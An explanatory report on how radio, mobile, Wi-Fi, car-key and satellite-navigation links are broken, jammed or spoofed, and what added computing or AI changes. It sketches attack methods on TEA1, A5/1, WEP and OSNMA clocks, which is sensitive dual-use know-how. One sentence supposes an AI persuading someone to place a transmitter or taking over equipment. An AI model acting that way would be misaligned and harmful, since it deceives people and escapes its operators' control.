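The difficult steps were aiming a cheap dish precisely and making sense of the signals, since equipment makers package data in their own undocumented formats. The best earlier public tool recovered internet packets from 15% of the team's non-television recordings, and the team's own software recovered them from 69%. AI models may well be good at deciphering such formats, but deciphering them doesn't take much processing power.

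Zhang and colleagues asked the companies why they hadn't encrypted the links. Encryption can require an extra licence fee, and Panasonic, which supplies in-flight Wi-Fi, said it could reduce a link's capacity by 20% to 30%. Some emergency services leave it off to make calls more reliable. Other organisations thought they had turned it on, and didn't notice the mistake because a link works normally without encryption. Television companies lose money when people watch for free, and two-thirds of the television transponders used scrambling.

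Iridium, a network of lower-flying satellites operating since 1998, has about 2.5 million subscribers. *Cybersecurity analysis of the Iridium satellite network* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a study in which European researchers found that Iridium's voice, messaging and data services have no encryption.

### TETRA and other deliberately short keys

TETRA is a European radio standard from 1995 that police forces, railways, ports and power companies use in more than 100 countries. It has four original ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, each with an 80-bit key. They are stream ciphers, which expand a short key into a long string of bits called a keystream. The radio combines the keystream with the message in the same way as a one-time pad.

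The European standards body ETSI showed these ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed strict non-disclosure agreements. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted three of them from a Motorola radio they had bought. AES-128 protected the code, but they worked out the key from the timing of the processor's table lookups.

The researchers found that TEA1 first compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits, and that the keystream depends only on those 32 bits and a public counter. An attacker therefore has 4.3 billion keys to try instead of 1.2 × 10^24. To recognise the right one, the attacker can use signalling messages that the network repeats four times in case some are lost. The network encrypts each copy with different keystream, but the right key decrypts all four to the same text. One GTX 1080, a gaming graphics card from 2016, tried every key in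 52 seconds. Each short key works on only one channel, but the full 80-bit key works across the network, and the researchers could recover it from three short keys in seven minutes.

Crypto Museum, a website about the history of cipher equipment, quotes one of TEA1's developers as saying that reducing the key to 32 bits was necessary to get export approval. ETSI denied that this was a backdoor. According to a statement in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, national security agencies helped to specify the standards. ETSI argued that 32 bits had been appropriate in the late 1990s, so the researchers broke TEA1 on a laptop from 1998, according to Crypto Museum. The weakness wasn't entirely secret, since a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006, cited in Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios?* (2023), described the encryption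 in TETRA radios for Iran as "less than 40-bits".

TEA2, which European emergency services use, and TEA3, its equivalent for other countries, keep all 80 bits of the key. According to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, ETSI published the ciphers after the researchers had extracted them. Publication made it easier for others to look for flaws. *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* (2025) shows that the part of TEA3 that holds the key splits into two 40-bit pieces, but the paper's attempts to turn this into a practical attack failed.

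Processing power alone could break an 80-bit key. At 10^21 keys a second, the average search would take ten minutes. Real AI chips would be much slower. If an H100 tested keys ten times as fast as the GTX 1080, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need a little over a year to find one key. Chips designed for the purpose would do much better, so a very rich attacker could break a few of these keys, but stealing a police radio would be much cheaper.

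An attacker can also get around the longer keys. The keystream depends on the time as well as the key, and the network broadcasts the time without any proof of where it came from. An attacker can transmit a false time and make a radio reuse the keystream from an earlier message, the same mistake that exposed the Soviet messages in Venona. The attack works with any of the ciphers. ETSI changed the standard to prevent it, but Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Midnight Blue, the researchers' company, found that the fix doesn't work.

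Some special forces and intelligence agencies add a second layer of encryption that runs from one radio to the other. In 2025 Midnight Blue examined a popular version made by the British company Sepura. One of its options is called AES-128 but cuts the key to 56 bits, the length of a DES key. It isn't clear who uses this option (Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*).

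Other standards have similar histories. In 2021 Christof Beierle and colleagues found that GEA-1, a cipher for early mobile internet, had a 64-bit key but only 40 bits of security, and that this was very unlikely to be accidental. Bluetooth let two devices negotiate a key length of one to sixteen bytes, partly to satisfy export rules. In 2019 Daniele Antonioli and colleagues showed that an attacker could interfere with the negotiation to make both devices use a one-byte key, which leaves 256 keys to try.

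### A5/1 and stored tables

GSM, the second-generation (2G) mobile phone standard, encrypts calls with a stream cipher called A5/1. It has a 64-bit key, though for years many networks set ten of the bits to zero. The designers kept A5/1 secret, but researchers reconstructed and published it in 1999.

Trying every 64-bit key for each call would be slow and expensive. Martin Hellman showed in 1980 how an attacker can do most of the work once, in advance, without storing all the results.

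Suppose a cipher has 100 keys, numbered 00 to 99, each of which turns the same known text into a two-digit number. The attacker encrypts the text with key 12 and gets 47. Using 47 as the next key gives 80, then 80 gives 31, and 31 gives 66. The attacker stores only the two ends of this chain, 12 and 66, and then starts another chain from a different key.

Later the attacker intercepts 31 and wants the key that produced it. Using 31 as a key gives 66, which is the end of a stored chain. The attacker recomputes that chain from its start until 31 appears, and finds that key 80 produced it.

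Longer chains save storage because a chain of a million keys takes up no more space than a short one. However, the attacker may need about a million steps to follow it. Chains can also merge and cover the same keys twice, so a table usually misses some keys.

A table like this doesn't work directly on GSM, which mixes a new public frame number into the cipher every few milliseconds. Attackers instead make tables of A5/1's internal states, the 64 bits it holds while producing keystream. They get some keystream by subtracting a predictable message, such as a routine notice from the network, from its encrypted version. Each burst contains 114 bits of keystream, which gives 51 overlapping stretches of 64 bits. Finding any of these in the tables is enough, so the tables can leave out most states. Attackers then run the cipher backwards from the matching state to recover the key.

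A complete list of states would fill about 150 million terabytes. In 2009 and 2010, Karsten Nohl and volunteers used graphics cards to produce tables of about two terabytes. With these, an ordinary computer could find the key to most calls within minutes. The same method works on scrambled satellite television, where many broadcasters use keys with only 48 unpredictable bits. *SOK* (2020), a survey of satellite security, reports that consumer hardware can decrypt most such streams in real time.

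Precomputed tables don't threaten AES-128, because making one that covers most of the keys takes about as much computation as a brute-force search. They help only when an attacker can complete one such search and wants to break many keys.

Many 2G networks later switched to A5/3, a better cipher for which nobody has comparable tables. More processing power would make a real difference against it, because its usual version still has a 64-bit key. One graphics processor testing a billion keys a second would take about 290 years on average to find a key. A thousand of them would take three and a half months and cost about $9 million at the prices Eric Lu paid to factor RSA-260.

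### WEP and car keys

The first encryption for Wi-Fi, WEP, came out in 1997 with a 40-bit key, again because of export rules. Later versions used 104-bit keys. At 10^21 keys a second, finding a 104-bit key by trial and error would take about 320 years on average, but in 2007 Erik Tews and two colleagues could find one in under a minute. Collecting enough traffic took most of that time, and the calculation took about three seconds on a laptop.

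WEP uses the RC4 stream cipher. To avoid repeating keystream, it puts a 24-bit number in front of the secret key for each packet and sends that number unencrypted. The number has only 16.8 million possible values. If the device picks them at random, a repeat is more likely than not after about 5,000 packets, and each repeat lets an eavesdropper cancel out the keystream.

Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir found a worse problem in 2001. RC4 mixes in its key one byte at a time. The first three bytes are the public number, so an eavesdropper can calculate the first three steps of the mixing. For certain public numbers, the first byte of keystream then reveals the next key byte about 5% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a random guess. The eavesdropper can work out that keystream byte because every packet starts with the same known byte. Each suitable packet suggests a value for the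 key byte, and after enough packets the right value has come up most often. The eavesdropper then repeats this for the next byte.

The attack finds each byte of the key separately, so the time it takes grows only in proportion to the key's length. A 104-bit key has 2^64 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key but takes a few times as long to find.

Electronic car keys identify themselves to the car with a shared secret. The car sends a random number, the key encrypts it with the secret and sends back part of the result, and the car checks the answer. One of the most common systems used an unpublished Texas Instruments cipher with a 40-bit key. In 2005, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and RSA Laboratories reconstructed the cipher and found secret keys in under an hour with sixteen programmable chips.

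Tesla was still selling cars with this cipher more than a decade later. In 2018 researchers at KU Leuven made a 5.4-terabyte table of all 2^40 possible keys, sorted by the response each produces to one particular number. A key fob's 24-bit response to that number narrowed the search to about 65,000 candidates, and its response to a second number identified the right one. The calculation took about two seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a computer costing about $35.

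Tesla moved to an 80-bit version of the cipher. In 2019 the same group found a mistake in the new key fob that let an attacker search for each 40-bit half of the key separately. That takes only twice as much work as searching for one 40-bit key, while searching for a full 80-bit key takes about a trillion times as much. Some other manufacturers used 80-bit keys that were partly or wholly predictable. In 2020 the researchers reported that Toyota had derived its keys from a serial number that the fob transmits to anyone who requests it, and that keys for some Kia and Hyundai cars had only 24 unpredictable bits.

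### Links with 128-bit and 256-bit keys

4G and 5G phones encrypt their traffic with AES or one of two other ciphers, all with 128-bit keys. Wi-Fi has used AES since WPA2 appeared in 2004. Sending this traffic by radio doesn't make it easier to decrypt, because brute force takes as much computation as it does for any other AES traffic.

| Link | Effective key length | Average search at 10^21 keys a second | Cheapest known way to get the key |
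|---|---|---|---|
| TETRA with TEA1 | 32 bits | 2 trillionths of a second | under a minute on a graphics card |
| Older car keys | 40 bits | half a billionth of a second | about two seconds with a stored table |
| Weakened TETRA end-to-end option | 56 bits | 36 microseconds | brute force |
| 2G calls with A5/1 | 64 bits | 9 thousandths of a second | minutes with stored tables |
| TETRA with TEA2 | 80 bits | 10 minutes | a TEA1 key, if the network also allows TEA1 |
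| Wi-Fi with WEP | 104 bits | 320 years | about a minute, mostly spent collecting traffic |
| 4G, 5G, WPA2 and WPA3 | 128 bits | 5.4 billion years | a guessed password or a stolen key |
| Military links with AES-256 | 256 bits | 1.8 × 10^48 years | a stolen key |

On home Wi-Fi, the password is usually weaker than the cipher. WPA2 calculates its keys from the password and numbers that the devices send unencrypted, so anyone who records a device joining the network can test password guesses on their own computer. WPA2 slows this down by hashing each guess thousands of times, but a 2022 graphics card still tests about 2.5 million guesses a second. It would try every eight-digit number in 40 seconds and every string of eight lower-case letters in less than a day, but it would need billions of years for a password of twelve random keyboard characters.

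Mistakes in how equipment uses a strong cipher can also expose traffic. In 2020 David Rupprecht and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum found that many 4G base stations reused keystream when a phone had two calls in quick succession. An eavesdropper could record the first call in encrypted form, phone one of the participants as soon as it ended and keep them talking. The eavesdropper knew what was said in the second call, so they could subtract it from the encrypted signal to recover the keystream, then use the keystream to decrypt the first call. Twelve of the 15 base stations the researchers tested had the problem.

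Attackers can also take mobile keys or messages from the companies that handle them. Each SIM card contains a secret that the operator also has, and both sides calculate their encryption keys from it. In 2015 The Intercept published documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described how British and American intelligence agencies had broken into Gemalto, a large maker of SIM cards, to copy these secrets in bulk. Gemalto said an attack had probably happened but denied that it had led to a massive theft. Encryption between the phone and the tower also gives no protection against someone inside the operator's network. More recently, hackers intercepted calls and texts, mainly of people in Taiwan, from inside such networks (Kovacs, 2026, *SilentAir Hackers Intercept Calls, SMS From Inside Mobile Networks*).

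Modern military radios generally use keys of 128 or 256 bits, some with classified ciphers that outsiders can't assess. The more common failure has been sending data unencrypted. In 2009 American forces in Iraq found video from their own Predator drones on militants' laptops. The drones had been transmitting it without encryption, and the militants captured it with a $26 program. Two years later, Matt Blaze and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania listened to US federal agents' radios, which supported AES encryption. In each city they studied, they heard on average more than 20 minutes of unencrypted sensitive conversation a day, often because agents hadn't realised that encryption was off.

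### Radio standards that depend on 256-bit curves

Some radio standards also use elliptic curves. If 256-bit curves are as weak as the rumours of December 2026 suggest, the effects would depend on how much an attacker gains from recovering one private key.

When two recent Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret using P-256. They then store a key derived from that secret and use it every time they reconnect. An eavesdropper who recorded the pairing and broke one of the two public keys could decrypt everything the devices sent each other until they paired again. But the eavesdropper would have to be nearby during pairing, and under the cube-root conjecture the electricity to break one key would cost roughly $11 million, which is more than access to most people's headphones or keyboards is worth.

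Older Bluetooth devices use a 192-bit curve, P-192. Pollard's rho needs about 2^96 steps to break it, or twice the reference budget. If the conjecture is right, the number of steps falls to 2^64, and decrypting a recording from an old wireless headset or car phone kit would take about $5 of electricity on the same kind of machine.

5G uses elliptic curves to hide who is using a phone. Every subscriber has a permanent identity number. In earlier networks, a fake base station could make a phone send this number unencrypted, which let police and spies track people. A 5G phone can encrypt the number with the operator's public key, which is stored on the SIM card. The standard offers two ways to do this, using either Curve25519 or P-256.

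This is a much better target than a Bluetooth pairing, because one operator key may serve millions of subscribers for years. Anyone who solved that key could identify all of those subscribers, including in old recordings. An intelligence agency might well pay $11 million for that. It couldn't listen to their calls, because the call keys come from the secret on the SIM card and involve no elliptic curves.

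WPA3, which the Wi-Fi Alliance introduced in 2018, also uses P-256 by default. Its method of joining a network, unlike WPA2's, prevents eavesdroppers from testing password guesses on a recording. Breaking P-256 would make such tests possible again, but each guess would require solving a new problem on the curve, which would take an impractical amount of computation. Someone who already knew the password, such as a former guest, could decrypt a recorded session by solving only one such problem.

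A WPA3 network can switch to the NSA's stopgap, the larger curve P-384, if its devices support it. Bluetooth pairing and the two standard methods in 5G have no larger curve to switch to. Post-quantum replacements would also have to fit into small radio packets. An ML-KEM-768 public key is about 18 times as long as the 64-byte P-256 key that a Bluetooth device sends, and a Bluetooth Low Energy packet holds only about 250 bytes.

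### How slowly radio equipment changes

After Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to T-Mobile, the company quickly turned encryption on. Most satellite terminals already support it, so fixing a link can be as simple as changing a setting and paying for a licence.

The owner of a TETRA network can't fix TEA1 that way, because the cipher is part of the standard and all radios on a network need the same one to communicate. The owner would have to update or replace every radio, which Meijer and colleagues expected to be infeasible for many networks.

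Phasing in the new cipher doesn't solve the problem, because a network that supports both TEA1 and a stronger cipher uses the same network key for both. Critical Comms reports that an attacker can recover the key from the TEA1 traffic and use it to decrypt the rest. The risk ends only when the owner disables TEA1 completely and then changes every key.

Taiwan's high-speed railway has used TETRA since it opened in 2007 and, according to The Next Web, appears never to have set up the regular changes of encryption keys that the system allows. A student, who was four years old when the line opened, later got into its radio network with a laptop and a software-controlled radio.

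Phones and laptops last a few years, but the average car on American roads is more than 12 years old. Tesla could fix its 2019 mistake with a software update that also reached the key fobs, but most older cars cannot receive one. Cars also keep old mobile networks in use. Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to call the emergency services automatically after a crash, and most of these systems work only on 2G or 3G. Operators that want to shut down 2G have to consider those cars and the lifts, alarms and electricity meters that also depend on it.

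## Jamming and forging radio signals

An attacker can disable a radio link without decrypting anything. Jamming drowns out a signal with a stronger one, and it works as well against a link protected by AES-256 as against one with no encryption. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver takes for genuine. It doesn't require breaking a cipher either, if the receiver never checks who sent its messages. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) explains that pilots experience the two very differently. Jamming is usually obvious because the GPS receiver can't produce a position, while a spoofed receiver may keep producing wrong positions.

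### Power and distance

Engineers measure received power in dBm, or decibels (dB) relative to a thousandth of a watt. Adding 10 dB multiplies the power by ten, and adding 20 dB multiplies it by a hundred. A GPS signal reaches the ground at about −128 dBm, or 1.6 × 10^-16 watts.

Suppose someone 10 km away transmits one watt on the same frequency, which is less than many handheld radios use. In free space, the power spreads over a sphere with a radius of 10 km and an area of 1.26 × 10^9 square metres. A simple antenna for this frequency collects the power that falls on about 29 square centimetres, so it receives

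1 W × 0.0029 m² ÷ (1.26 × 10^9 m²) ≈ 2.3 × 10^-12 W,

or about −86 dBm. That is some 40 dB stronger than GPS. The satellites transmit more power, but they are about 2,000 times as far away, and a signal weakens with the square of the distance.

| Distance of a one-watt transmitter | Received power | Compared with GPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | −66 dBm | 1.4 million times stronger |
| 10 km | −86 dBm | 14,000 times stronger |
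| 100 km | −106 dBm | 140 times stronger |

A GPS receiver has a copy of the signal's pattern, so it can detect the signal in much stronger noise. If it fails when the interference is about a thousand times stronger than the signal, a one-watt transmitter can jam it from up to 38 km away. Doubling that range takes four watts, and multiplying it by ten takes a hundred. The transmitter also needs a fairly clear path to the receiver. Hills or the curve of the Earth protect many receivers on the ground, but an airliner at an altitude of 10 km has a line of sight to transmitters up to about 400 km away.

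None of these figures depends on computing. A machine running at 10^21 operations a second can't make a one-watt transmitter stronger or bring it closer. An AI in a distant data centre would first need a transmitter near the target, so it would have to either persuade someone to put one there or take over equipment already in place.

Spoofing satellite navigation takes less power than jamming it, because a false signal only has to be somewhat stronger than the real one. Spoofing takes more care, since the signals from several simulated satellites have to be consistent with each other. But the format of civilian navigation signals is public, and an ordinary computer can generate them.

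### Aircraft that lose GPS

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, estimated that aircraft lost GPS 59 times per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, according to The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025). Most of that increase came before 2025. In February 2026, IATA's *Safety Risk Assessment GNSS Interference* (2026) put the 2025 rate only slightly above the 2024 rate, though late reports could still raise it. (GNSS is the general term for GPS, Europe's Galileo and similar satellite systems.)

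Incident counts are less consistent. Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) reports that jamming has risen 67% and spoofing 193% since 2023, but Nigerian NewsDirect (2025) quoted IATA's head as saying that spoofing rose 500% between 2023 and 2024. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the UN's aviation agency recorded 36,253 interference events in 21 months, while a separate group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. These totals evidently depend on who is counting and how, so the rate per flight is probably a better guide to the trend.

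If that rate applied to all 38.7 million flights that IATA (2026) counted in 2025, aircraft would have lost GPS more than two million times. There were 51 accidents that year from all causes. Airliners can also navigate with motion sensors and ground beacons, and Careen stresses in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* that aircraft can still navigate safely without GPS. Losing GPS does give crews and controllers more work, and IATA wants governments to keep the beacons until there are good alternatives.

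Spoofing is more worrying when nobody notices it. The European Commission (2025) says a growing number of users, including airlines, get positions that are wrong by hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it. These errors are most common around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East.

GPS interference also occurs far from any war. On 9 November 2026, it affected dozens of aircraft over and near the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (HEXBIRD, 2026) counts about 80 aircraft that lost GPS during a 19-minute period, and uses lines of sight to place the source at sea level north of the island of Texel. A widely used daily map of interference showed nothing unusual that day.

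Suspected spoofing near Dallas in 2022 delayed more than 230 departures, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* from GAO, Congress's auditor. Jamming affected Denver's airport the same year, and in 2012 a truck driver accidentally interfered with a system at Newark's airport. GAO found that the US aviation regulator still has no real-time monitoring for such interference and can investigate only after someone reports it.

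### False stop signals on Polish railways

Polish trains have a safety system called radio-stop, which triggers an emergency stop when a train's radio picks up a short series of audio tones. The system doesn't check who sent the tones. Łukasz Olejnik, a security researcher quoted by Schneier (2023) in *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*, said that anyone with $30 of radio equipment could transmit them, and that this had been described on Polish forums and YouTube for years.

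Over a weekend in August 2023, false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). The following Tuesday, false signals stopped another 25 in four regions. Railway staff also reportedly heard the Russian national anthem on their radios, which led to fears of sabotage. Police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, one a serving police officer. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) cites a cybersecurity website's assessment that the incidents were most likely a prank. That is plausible, because Poland already recorded around 500 false stop signals a year, some from thieves trying to rob freight trains.

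Forging the radio-stop signal lets an attacker stop a train but not drive it. According to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023), the railway operator said that radio-stop is separate from the equipment that controls traffic, and that passengers were never in danger. In a later case, however, Poland's internal security agency said that a 57-year-old man had risked a major disaster by stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for over a year (ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*). Officers caught him in the act in April 2025, with his transmitting equipment. Because a radio attacker has to be near the target, he risks being caught at the scene, unlike someone breaking into a server from abroad.

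An emergency signal is hard to secure because it must work immediately, from any railway radio, for any train in range. Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament that it couldn't switch off the old system until digital radio was running, and couldn't give a completion date for the 13,800 km project (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025)). Digital radio was due to cover about 1,500 km by early 2026, and the operator says it greatly reduces the risk of false alarms (PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową* (2026)). The new system is based on 2G mobile technology, which has its own weaknesses, but forging its signals takes more than a $30 radio.

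### Aircraft and drones that trust any sender

Most airliners continually broadcast their identity, position and speed through a system called ADS-B. The messages are unencrypted so that all aircraft and control centres can read them, and they have no digital signature. In 2012 Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon showed that cheap radio equipment could produce convincing messages from aircraft that didn't exist. Defense Daily's *GAO Report* describes a later warning that the system was vulnerable to electronic warfare and cyberattacks.

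Adding signatures to ADS-B messages would mean changing their format, because the usual message has 112 bits, only 56 of them for data, and a P-256 signature takes 512. Controllers can instead check reported positions against radar, or against the times at which a message reaches several ground stations. A single transmitter on the ground can't easily reproduce the arrival times of messages from an aircraft flying overhead.

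Many small drones use an open message format called MAVLink. Version 2 added an option to authenticate commands with a secret key shared by the drone and its controller. A drone with this option turned off may obey a correctly formatted command from a stranger.

An attacker can also redirect a drone without sending it any commands, so encrypting the command link does not prevent this kind of attack. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a hovering helicopter drone from about 600 metres away. The signals indicated that it was rising, so its autopilot made it descend until a safety pilot took over.

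### Galileo's signed messages

Galileo offers civilian users some protection against forged signals. On 24 July 2025 it officially began authenticating its navigation messages, which tell receivers where the satellites are and what time it is (European GNSS Service Centre, *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*, 2026). Since December 2025, new trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph (the device that records driving time) that can use this authentication.

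Galileo's signal has room for only 40 bits of authentication data every two seconds, so signing every message in the usual way isn't practical. *Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2025) describes a method in which each satellite sends its data with a short tag, which the operator calculates from the data and a secret key. About 30 seconds later, the satellite reveals the key, and the receiver uses it to check the tag. Anyone can then use that key to make false tags, but the receiver rejects them because they arrive too late.

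The receiver also has to know that the key came from Galileo. The operator makes a long chain of keys in advance, each the hash of the one before, and reveals them in reverse order. A receiver can hash a new key and check that the result matches the previous key, but an attacker can't run the hash backwards to get the next one. The operator digitally signs the last key it made, which is public from the start. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Signal-in-Space Interface Control Document* (2022) allows this signature to use either P-256 or the larger curve P-521.

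An attacker who doesn't know the key can't check guesses at a 40-bit tag on a computer. This makes the tag harder to break than the 40-bit secrets in some car keys, which take seconds. Finding the 128-bit key by reversing the hash would take about 2^128 trials, and the attacker would have to finish within 30 seconds.

If the rumours about 256-bit curves are right, the signature is a better target. An attacker who recovered a P-256 signing key could sign the start of a false chain and then calculate valid tags for any message. A government might think the key worth $11 million in electricity, since it would work against every receiver. The attacker would still need transmitters near the victims, and Galileo could move to P-521 without changing the specification.

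Moving to post-quantum signatures would be harder. *Assessment of cryptographic approaches for a quantum-resistant Galileo OSNMA* (Junquera-Sánchez, Hernando-Ramiro and colleagues, 2023) found that the main obstacle is the size of the signatures and keys. The OSNMA format divides a signed message into at most 16 blocks of 104 bits, or 1,664 bits. The smallest ML-DSA signature is nearly twelve times that long.

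A satellite navigation receiver can calculate the wrong position even if nobody has broken the cryptography. It works out its distance from each satellite by timing the signal, so a delay of one millionth of a second adds 300 metres. Galileo authenticates the contents of the message but not the time it arrives, so an attacker may be able to delay and rebroadcast genuine signals. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document* (2025) therefore says that people should not use the service where lives depend on it unless they also use additional certified systems.

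The receiver's clock is another weak point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial receivers and two software-based ones in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*. By setting a receiver's clock back, they could make it accept keys that Galileo had already revealed. Their false signals then passed authentication on all four receivers and produced positions the researchers had chosen. They broke no cipher, but they needed access to the receiver's time source and a nearby transmitter that could overpower the satellites' signals. The false-time attack on TETRA police radios exploits a similar flaw.

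Galileo is testing an additional service that encrypts part of the signal used for timing (European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*). This should make false distances harder to produce. No form of authentication prevents jamming.

### Defences against jamming

A radio that uses frequency hopping changes channel many times a second, in an order that the sender and receiver calculate from a shared secret. Without that order, a jammer has to spread its power across all the channels. With 100 channels, each gets a hundredth of the power, which has the same effect as moving the jammer ten times farther away. Breaking the cipher that produces the order would let the jammer concentrate its power on the right channel.

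A jammer could also listen for each hop and follow it, but its signal takes time to reach the receiver. If a hop lasts 10 microseconds and the route through the jammer is more than 3 km longer than the direct one, the interference arrives after the radio has changed frequency. A faster computer can't shorten that delay, which comes from the speed of light.

An attacker can use a directional antenna to concentrate power on a target. A defender can combine several small antennas to cancel signals from the jammer's direction while still receiving the satellites. If this weakens the interference by 30 dB, the one-watt jammer's range falls from 38 km to about 1.2 km. Several jammers in different directions are harder to cancel.

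Some drones avoid radio altogether. Since 2024, Russian and Ukrainian forces have flown large numbers of attack drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, often for 10 km or more. The fibre carries commands and video, so the other side has no radio signal to jam, forge or locate. The drone has to carry the spool, though, and the fibre can break or snag on trees.

### What AI adds

AI can make better use of a radio's limited power. An attacker has to recognise a signal before imitating it or jamming it efficiently. In 2018 Tim O'Shea, Tamoghna Roy and Charles Clancy trained a neural network to tell apart 24 ways of encoding information in a radio wave. With strong simulated signals it was right 99.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for a conventional method. It also matched the conventional method's accuracy on signals about 5 dB weaker, which is equivalent to listening from 1.8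 times as far away. Recognising the type of signal doesn't decrypt the message it carries.

AI can also help a jammer choose when to transmit. Tugba Erpek, Yalin Sagduyu and Yi Shi simulated a jammer that watched a radio channel and learned to predict which transmissions would succeed. By interfering only with those, it cut the traffic that got through from about 0.77 packets per time slot to 0.05. The transmitter recovered some of the loss by occasionally making a bad choice on purpose, which gave the jammer misleading training data. Good timing saves energy and makes the jammer harder to find, but the jamming signal must still be strong enough at the receiver to disrupt reception.

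AI's largest practical effect may be on drones that lose their radio link. Jammers are often most effective near the target, where a pilot needs the video most. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the drone follows it by camera for the rest of the flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that such guidance had raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled test, so the true improvement could be quite different.

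Drone racing provides a more carefully measured result. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel reported that their AI-controlled drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It flew on a course it had trained for, using its own camera, motion sensors and computer. The computer could do roughly 10^12 operations a second, a billionth of the reference rate.

Guiding a drone this way takes good software and a small chip, not a huge computer. Once a drone can finish its flight alone, jamming the command link no longer stops it. If it also accepts no further commands, forged ones can't redirect it. Smoke or camouflage may still make it lose the target.
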